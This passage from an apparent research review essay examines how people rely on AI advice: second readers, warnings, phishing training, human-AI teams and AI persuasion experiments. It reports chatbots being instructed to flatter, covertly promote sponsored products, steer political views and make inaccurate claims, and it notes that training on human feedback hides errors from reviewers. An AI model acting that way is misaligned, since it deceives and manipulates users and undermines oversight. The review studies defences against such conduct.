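The procedure also takes more work. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so each case took 1.2 to 1.5 human judgments on average, compared with one when a person received advice. A fairer test would use the same amount of labour for both methods. Berger and colleagues suggest making the most skilled people the tiebreakers, so that they see only the disputed cases. Low performers backed by a highly skilled tiebreaker were 17 points more accurate than when they worked with AI advice.

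Voting also requires answers that can match. Two people and an AI can vote on whether a mole is cancerous, but they have no obvious way to vote on three different drafts of a contract. On the other hand, the first person always works unaided, which should help preserve skills that people may lose when they rely on AI.

### Second readers in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening used independent second judgments long before AI. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree about whether the woman needs more tests, they discuss the case or a third radiologist decides. Double reading is a built-in safeguard, but it is expensive because most of the women screened are healthy.

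A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a way to use second readers more selectively. For half the women, radiologists followed standard double reading without AI. For the other half, an AI system first estimated how likely each scan was to show cancer. Two radiologists read the scans with high scores, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

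In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those the radiologists missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The medical news site ecancer reported that month that interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. If standard practice takes two readings per scan, AI-supported screening took about 1.1, so only a small share of scans still had a second reader.

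This trial is better evidence than any of the online experiments because it comes from specialists doing their normal work with real patients. But it doesn't show that independent judgments were responsible for the result. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, and the trial can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of choosing which scans needed two readers. Detecting a larger share of cancers at screening also doesn't necessarily save lives, since some cancers found that way grow too slowly to cause harm.

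When AI scores determine which scans get a second reader, a scan that shows cancer can receive a low score and miss the second reading it needs. The trial's results suggest that, with this system, such cases were too few to outweigh the benefits. Under Berger and colleagues' procedure, the first radiologist would read the scan without seeing the AI's assessment, and a second would read it if the first disagreed with the AI. They mention mammography as a case where the extra readings might be worth their cost, but none of their ten datasets covers it.

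### How a second opinion changes the first

In the cases discussed so far, the first adviser has been the same with or without a second one. But a human adviser may behave differently on learning that someone else will be consulted. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four experiments on this, with advisers who stood to gain from misleading people.

The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 301 were filled in. The person receiving the advice saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more. Some people also heard from a second adviser, who could see the whole grid but didn't know the exact number, and who earned money only if the estimate was accurate.

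In the first experiment, 78.7% of advisers who knew of a second adviser exaggerated by at least 10 dots, compared with 50.5% of those who knew of none. The first group also said they cared more about their own payoff and less about helping. In the second experiment, exaggeration increased even when the second opinion was optional and cost $2, so advisers couldn't know whether anyone would buy it.

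People were still better off with two advisers. In the first experiment, 48.0% of those with two advisers estimated the number correctly, compared with 29.2% of those with one, because the honest second opinion more than made up for the extra bias in the first. But people gave the biased advice some weight even though they knew how the biased adviser was paid.

In the third experiment, some second advisers knew the exact number, while others had only ten seconds to look at the grid. A second opinion cost either 50 cents or $3. When it was both expert and cheap, 44.6% of first advisers exaggerated, compared with 67.3% in the other groups. Sah and Loewenstein think they exaggerated less because they feared exposure. In the fourth experiment, the prospect of repeat business also reduced exaggeration and removed the extra bias that a second opinion had caused.

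An AI model doesn't earn $10 for a wrong answer, but the people who build and sell it face similar choices. A company that expects customers to check everything may feel less obliged to fix the model's errors, especially if the checks are too weak to reveal them. Human reviewers may also take less care when they know someone else will look at the same case, though Sah and Loewenstein didn't test advisers who had nothing to gain from being wrong.

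## Experiments that test both approaches side by side

A law firm choosing between training its staff and changing its software can't settle the question by ranking effect sizes from separate studies. Debiasing training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, while defaults and similar nudges changed behaviour by 0.58 before correction for publication bias. But the first figure comes mostly from test questions about bias, and the second from choices such as what to eat. A standard deviation also depends on how much a study's participants differ, so the same improvement can produce different effect sizes in different studies.

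Researchers usually test a safeguard while it is switched on, but test training after it has ended, sometimes months later. Because people forget what they learn, training will look better against the same safeguard if it is tested after five minutes than after five months.

Studies also measure different outcomes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that a user can doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without checking. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people doubted or checked its answers. Even the measures of reliance varied, from choosing the right car to correcting an AI's text.

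Experiments that try both approaches on similar people, with the same task and the same measure of success, avoid most of these problems.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a program that monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulation. It appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate language model checks every reply, and when it detects manipulation, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to reconsider. The program is a built-in safeguard, but a weak one because the user can ignore it.

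The researchers had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. They had instructed the chatbot to use five tactics at fixed points in each conversation: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, bringing up topics nobody had asked about, and giving harmful advice. After each attempt, participants had to make a choice. In the Paris conversation, for example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence. The hotel it praised cost more and had lower ratings on Google, which participants could look up.

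The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups had no briefing but saw the dog's warnings during the conversation. One could dismiss each warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

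In the table, compliance is how often people chose what the chatbot favoured after a manipulative message. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

| Protection | Compliance | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

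Only the group with dismissible warnings complied significantly less than the unprotected group. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings. The differences in flagging were not significant, and the median participant in every group flagged no manipulative messages.

These results give little reason to prefer warnings to briefings. With only 30 people in each group, the true benefit of dismissible warnings could plausibly be anything from about 8 to 28 percentage points, and the 6-point gap between those warnings and the plain briefing could easily be due to chance. Averaged over the two versions of each, compliance was about 60% with a briefing and 58% with warnings. There is also some evidence that briefings work. The two briefing groups together complied about 12 points less than the unprotected group, a gap that is unlikely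 to be due to chance, although combining groups after seeing the results gives weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that warnings would work best when they required a reply, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Compliance was instead higher with the reply than without it, but the difference was not significant.

The semi-scripted conversations made the groups comparable, but they also limit what can be concluded from the results. People who accepted a suggestion after the chatbot complimented their taste were not necessarily overrelying on it, because the suggestion may have been good. Participants also had little to lose, since nobody had to pay for the hotel or give the presentation.

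The experiment also doesn't show whether the warnings helped people tell manipulative messages from ordinary ones or made them more doubtful of everything the chatbot suggested. Participants made some choices after ordinary messages too, but the published compliance figures cover only the manipulative ones. In the group with dismissible warnings, the dog barked about 13 times per person, and about a third of those warnings followed messages that weren't scripted to be manipulative.

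### Changing behaviour without recognition

Dismissible warnings changed people's choices without making them flag more messages. Perhaps people saw no point in flagging a message when a warning had already appeared, but that doesn't explain why they also reported less manipulation afterwards, with an average rating of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.5 in the unprotected group. The warnings may have led people to examine the options more carefully, for instance by comparing the hotels' prices, without convincing them that the chatbot was manipulating them. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest increase in awareness.

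Some people recognised manipulation but went along with it anyway. Participants flagged claims of human experience more than any other tactic, 14% of the time, yet they accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. Participants who did better on a separate test of spotting fake news flagged slightly more messages but were not detectably less likely to comply. Teaching people to name manipulative tactics may therefore raise their scores on a recognition test without changing what they do.

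### A disclaimer and two ways of presenting advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer, which depends on vigilance, with two changes to the advice. They recruited 400 people and analyzed results from 397. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

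One group saw the plain advice. The others saw one of three versions:

- **Disclaimer.** A sentence at the end told people to verify the information.
- **Uncertainty highlighting.** Red or pink marked the words that the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- **Implicit answer.** On the logic questions, the advice argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

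The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last column gives d′, the discrimination measure used earlier, calculated from the other two columns.

| Version | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.7 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.4 |
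| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance. People with those versions also rejected more correct advice, but those increases were not significant on their own. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate at which people accepted correct advice divided by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, from about 1.2 to 1.6.

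The disclaimer's success is weak evidence for vigilance. Its p-value was 0.04, and it was the only significant improvement in that ratio among 12 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. None of the three versions differed significantly from the plain advice in final accuracy on the logic questions. Participants got 36% of these questions right alone and 46% with advice, while always copying the AI would have gotten them about 50%.

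None of the versions significantly improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. The implicit answer, which left people to finish the calculation themselves, had the clearest drawback. These people ignored good advice 33% of the time, compared with 9% for those given plain advice, though they also ignored bad advice more often (43% versus 15%). Some probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

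Highlighting may have failed for a different reason. A language model can assign similar probabilities to two synonyms but a high probability to a false conclusion, so a highlighted word doesn't necessarily mark a doubtful claim. People given highlighted advice also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people given plain advice did.

Every group answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment measures what each version adds to cognitive forcing. The experiment typically took about ten minutes, too short for people to tire of the disclaimer.

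Other research suggests that general disclaimers have little effect. In a review by Blanchard and colleagues, they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures covered. In one study, the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, because they direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong.

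### A lesson combined with a reminder

Pairing two measures can work even when neither works alone. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The studies tested an inoculation video about emotional manipulation, using headlines based on actual true and false stories and varying whether the headlines contained emotional manipulation.

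The video helped people recognise the tactic but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. This may be because true headlines can be just as emotional as false ones, so spotting the emotion doesn't help people judge whether a headline is true. In the larger meta-analysis described earlier, inoculation did help people tell reliable news from unreliable. Pennycook and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research used invented material that made no true or false claims.

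When the researchers added an accuracy prompt, meant to make people think about whether information is true, people became better at telling true headlines from false ones because they believed the true ones more. The equivalent for AI advice would be less underreliance, so the result is not direct evidence that the combination protects people from wrong answers.

These studies also did not combine training with a safeguard. The researchers gave the accuracy prompt with the lesson, so people still had to apply both when they judged the headlines. A prompt that appeared with every headline would be closer to a safeguard.

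Accuracy prompts have done better on a different measure, people's willingness to share false headlines. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* found that the prompts reduced it across 20 experiments. People can share things they don't believe, so a prompt may change what they share without changing what they think is true. In the eight experiments that included attention checks, the prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks.

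### Phishing at work

Employers have tested both vigilance training and built-in safeguards against phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or file, or giving away a password. The tests ran for months at a time, on thousands of people doing their normal jobs. Phishing emails differ from AI advice in that employees haven't asked for them and usually lose little by ignoring them. The usual training is a fake phishing email, followed by a page of advice for anyone who falls for it.

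*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment at a large company, which sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The company randomly varied whether the emails carried a warning and whether employees who fell for one, by taking a dangerous action such as entering a password, saw a training page. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from the published totals.

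| What employees had | Fake emails they fell for |
|---|---|
| No warning | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning, with reasons | 2.3% |
| No training page | 3.7% |
| Training page | 4.6% |

Warnings reduced dangerous actions by about two thirds, while training increased them by about a quarter, possibly because it gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the experiment, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. However, only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page.

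The comparison overstates the benefit of warnings because they appeared only on fake phishing emails, so they were always right. A real filter would miss some attacks and mark some harmless messages, and employees might learn to ignore its warnings. The training was voluntary, and Lain and colleagues did not test whether requiring it would have worked better.

A newer experiment found that training helped only slightly. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked a link saw either one of four kinds of training or, in the comparison group, an error page. The training groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the comparison group's.

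The apparent benefit of training depended heavily on the email. When the email was about a login problem, about 1.1% of the trained groups clicked, two thirds fewer than the 3.4% in the comparison group. When it was about holiday policy, about 30.8% of the trained groups clicked, compared with 31.0% of the comparison group. A researcher who had used only one of these emails would have concluded that training was either very effective or useless.

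The small average benefit partly reflects how little training people received. They saw the training page only if they clicked, and in a typical month about 10% did. They spent no measurable time on the page in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the kind of training, and completed only 24% of the sessions. The 1.7-point difference is therefore a fair estimate of what the employer gained, but it probably understates how much the lesson could help someone who studied it.

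People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one but didn't complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed a page of ordinary text showed no such advantage, which suggests the interactive lesson itself may have helped. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

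The company in Lain and colleagues' study also used vigilance without needing it from everyone, by giving employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Participants reported only about 9% of the fake ones, but about a tenth of those reports arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, somebody would very probably report it in that time, which would let the company protect everyone else.

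Employees' reports were right about 68% of the time, which was good enough because a second, stricter filter examined them, leaving the company's IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. During the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails, which the researchers linked to 252 large campaigns.

A law firm could add a similar button to its AI tool, so that a lawyer who found an invented case could protect colleagues from it. The button would work less well than it does for phishing, because attackers send the same email to many people, while a chatbot writes a new answer each time. A report would help others only if the AI repeated the mistake.

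### Combining training with safeguards

These experiments don't establish whether training and a safeguard together work better than the safeguard alone. No group in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment received both the briefing and the warnings. Some employees in Lain and colleagues' study received both warnings and training, but the published analysis covers each measure separately. The trial in which AI-trained physicians saw traffic lights suggests that adding a safeguard to training can help, but it doesn't show whether adding training to a safeguard does.

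Combining the two could even work worse than the safeguard alone. Suppose a safeguard leads users to reject 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while training alone leads them to reject 30% and 10%. If the two work independently, users with both will reject 72% of wrong answers and 19% of right ones. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, adding the training would lead users to reject 2.4 more wrong answers in every 100 answers, but also 7.2 more right ones.

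Training is more likely to be useful if it teaches people something the safeguard doesn't do for them. A warning can flag a doubtful citation for a lawyer, but the lawyer still has to know how to look it up and what to do if it doesn't exist. The French pupils who practised with a chatbot seemed to recover better after rejecting a good prompt, which suggests that such skills can be taught. To find out whether teaching them adds anything to a safeguard, researchers would need to compare four groups: training only, safeguard only, both, and neither. They would need to give each group both right and wrong advice, then test everyone again some months later.

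## What happens as AI becomes more accurate and more persuasive

An experiment can measure how well user training or safeguards work with one particular AI, but AI models keep changing. More accurate models give users fewer wrong answers, but if those models are also more persuasive, users may find the remaining wrong answers harder to resist. Some ways of making a chatbot more persuasive also make it less accurate.

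### The rising cost of doubt

According to the break-even formula, a user who is right 60% of the time alone must be at least 2.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the user's own accuracy is unchanged, the ratio rises to 12.7. It rises because the AI's right answers now outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so rejecting right advice causes more errors in total.

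Few people come close to such a ratio. Even the most discriminating group in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, with a ratio of about 5.4, could improve on an AI only if the AI was right less than about 91% of the time.

A user can raise the ratio by rejecting only the most doubtful answers, but then most wrong answers get through. The table shows how much a user can reject before becoming less accurate than the AI. It assumes the user is right 60% of the time alone and has a d′ of 1, which is better discrimination than people showed in the meal-planning experiment.

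| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Wrong answers rejected at break-even | Right answers rejected at break-even | Gain from perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 | 59% | 22% | 12 points |
| 90% | 6 | 21% | 3% | 6 points |
| 95% | 12.7 | 5% | 0.4% | 3 points |
| 99% | 66 | almost none | almost none | 0.6 points |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, this user would have to let through about 95% of its wrong answers just to match its accuracy.

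These figures apply to people who act on a feeling of doubt and answer for themselves. Looking something up can be much better at separating wrong answers from right ones. If filing software flags 95% of invented citations and 0.5% of real ones, its ratio is 190, well above the threshold in the last row. As AI improves, a feeling of doubt becomes a worse reason to override it, but a precise check can still be worthwhile.

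The total number of errors can also rise as AI becomes more accurate, if people use it much more. A firm that gets 1,000 AI answers a month at 80% accuracy receives 200 wrong answers. If it later gets 10,000 a month at 95% accuracy, it receives 500.

### Errors too rare to notice

People find it hard to stay alert for something that seldom happens, but the formula treats rejection rates as if users could choose them. Psychologists have studied this problem with visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists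 and airport screeners, as well as in drivers watching for hazards.

One explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to this. Another explanation is that people become less willing to report a target, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. This reluctance is partly sensible, because someone who has learned that errors are rare should need more evidence before rejecting an answer, as the break-even formula implies.

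The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also caused more false alarms.

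An employer could try something similar by planting known mistakes in an AI's output and telling reviewers which ones they missed. It is uncertain whether this would work for AI advice, because a wrong legal argument may be harder to recognize than the knife a screener looks for in a suitcase.

Employers may also have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate, as in an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). A likely reason is that a supervisor who approves everything without looking will then nearly always be right.

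The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Developers often train models on human feedback, which rewards answers that look correct to the people judging them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers will therefore tend to miss the remaining errors. This is an argument about AI-generated research, not an experimental result, but the same kind of training shapes ordinary chatbots.

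Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

### The case for deferring

If people usually make outcomes worse when they override a more accurate AI, perhaps they should just defer to it. Research on human-AI teams gives this objection considerable support.

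Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. When people were better than AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better, the team did worse than AI alone by 0.54.

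In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer models have not changed the pattern. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI that draws on almost entirely different studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measure of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and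 the researchers made only small checks. In an exploratory analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) measured how much people could still add to an AI's accuracy. The study compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of a few people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers gave 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

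Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on questions where the AI was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But seeing the AI's reasoning mostly helped people agree with it when it was right. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on those questions and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong.

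So an ordinary user who knows that an AI is better at some task should usually accept its answer. But users seldom know this. The researchers in these studies could compare the AI's answers with the correct ones, while someone asking about an unusual tax problem has only a general impression of how reliable the AI is. Safeguards can also work when users defer to the AI. For example, filing software can look up a citation without the lawyer having to overrule the AI.

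The case for deferring also depends on the AI's errors being accidental. A model could be right 95% of the time overall and still give slanted advice on the few subjects where its developer or an advertiser has something to gain.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

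Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Developers could gain more from further training aimed at persuasion, which raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and from better instructions, which raised it by up to 27%.

One training method used a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small model that anyone can download moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to companies with the largest models.

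Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Emotional stories and appeals to people's moral values worked less well.

Many of those facts were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions predicted to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

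These results give users another reason not to treat detail as a sign of knowledge, because the instruction that produced the most factual claims also made those claims less reliable. A change in someone's political opinion doesn't necessarily mean they relied too much on AI, though, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses.

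| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. The AI was no more persuasive than the debaters when it had to write about as much as they did and take as long over each message.

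The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it makes. At full speed, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take a user over an hour, while the conversation itself typically lasted 14 minutes.

Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. To be vigilant, people need some sign that an answer is wrong, and in these conversations they hardly ever noticed one.

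People who talked to the AI also gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by less than 7p. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months among people who answered again.

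### Steering people in ordinary use

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular issue. AI has fewer chances to persuade people in everyday use, and a field experiment suggests how much that matters.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. Some got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then, after the eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

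The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure detected a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open one.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Brief remarks also persuaded people less than a sustained argument. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

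This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change political opinions through a chatbot's passing remarks, but it is less reassuring about advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which mortgage to take has raised the subject and wants a detailed answer, so the chatbot isn't limited to passing remarks.

Shopping is closer to that situation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so those books were no better on average than the rest.

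| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column is an average score, in which people who noticed no bias count as zero.)

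The warning and labels roughly doubled detection but did not significantly reduce how many people chose a sponsored book. They may have helped a little, since the data are compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled groups also came from separate studies a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The chatbot did much of its steering by casting doubt on the other books or describing them flatly. Labeling the sponsored book doesn't address this. How much harm the steering did is less clear. People with a promoted book were about as willing to keep it instead of taking $1 as people in the other groups were to keep theirs, though about 5% of those with a promoted book changed their minds after learning about the steering.

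A warning worked much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%) without significantly lowering their general trust in AI.

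This is some of the best evidence for vigilance from any AI experiment, but it doesn't show whether people became more discerning. The chatbot nearly always argued against what participants already thought, so a warning that only made them more stubborn would have looked equally successful. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to test whether such warnings block accurate or beneficial persuasion too.

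The two experiments may have had different results because people started with different amounts of knowledge. Someone warned about political persuasion can fall back on an existing opinion, while someone choosing among unfamiliar books knows little about them except what the chatbot has said. If so, warnings will protect people least on subjects they know little about, where they most need advice.

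### Defences that survive conviction

As AI becomes more persuasive, defences that require the user to feel doubt become less reliable. A good way to test a defence is to ask whether it would still work if the user found the AI fully convincing.

| Defence | If the user is fully convinced | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| General scepticism | Fails, because the user sees nothing to doubt | Inference, supported by low detection of false claims |
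| Warnings | Fail, unless they keep the user from becoming convinced | Tested, with mixed results |
| Explanations by the AI | Usually fail and may add to the persuasion | Mostly inference |
| Answering first, with revision allowed | Fails, because the user changes the answer | Partly tested |
| A second AI | Works only if disagreement triggers a step the user can't skip | Inference |
| Independent aggregation | Works, because nobody votes after hearing the AI's case | Tested for accuracy, but not against persuasive AI |

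Scepticism and warnings can only help before the user is convinced. Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that this help can still be valuable. But if a warning always halves the effect of persuasion, an AI twice as persuasive as today's would influence warned users as much as today's AI influences unwarned ones.

Warnings may do more if they appear during the conversation and point to the suspect passage. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half of them saw each manipulative tactic named on screen, with an explanation of its hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the direction the chatbot was steering them than those of the other participants.

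Explanations are a doubtful defence because an AI persuades with the same facts and reasons it uses to explain. They help when the user can check them easily, such as a line drawn through a maze. Helping people weigh the alternatives may work better than defending one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this approach, called evaluative AI, with people who had to choose the legal provision that applied to online content. When the AI was wrong, people using evaluative AI chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than those given conventional explanations. But an AI designed to sell something could still slant the comparison, as the book-selling chatbot did.

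Answering before consulting an AI doesn't always protect people from being persuaded by it. Participants in the debating study rated their opinion before each conversation and could change it afterwards. Of those who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. Answering first may have reduced these shifts, but the study can't show whether it did, because every group answered first. An initial answer does leave a record, so a supervisor could see that a doctor had changed a diagnosis after consulting the AI and ask why.

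A second AI could expose the first one's errors by arguing against it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports findings consistent with lying convincingly being harder than refuting a lie, but it leaves open whether this will hold for much more capable models. A user who is already convinced can also ignore the second AI. A rule that sends every disagreement between the AIs to another person would prevent this, but it would miss any mistake that both AIs make.

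Independent aggregation is the only defence in the table that persuasion during the task can't defeat, because people judge the case without hearing from the AI. But as AI becomes more accurate, people must also be more accurate for this defence to help. For the procedure with a human tiebreaker to outperform the AI alone, each person must be right more than 81% of the time if the AI is right 95% of the time, and more than 91% if the AI is right 99% of the time. People who don't hear the AI's arguments also can't learn from them.

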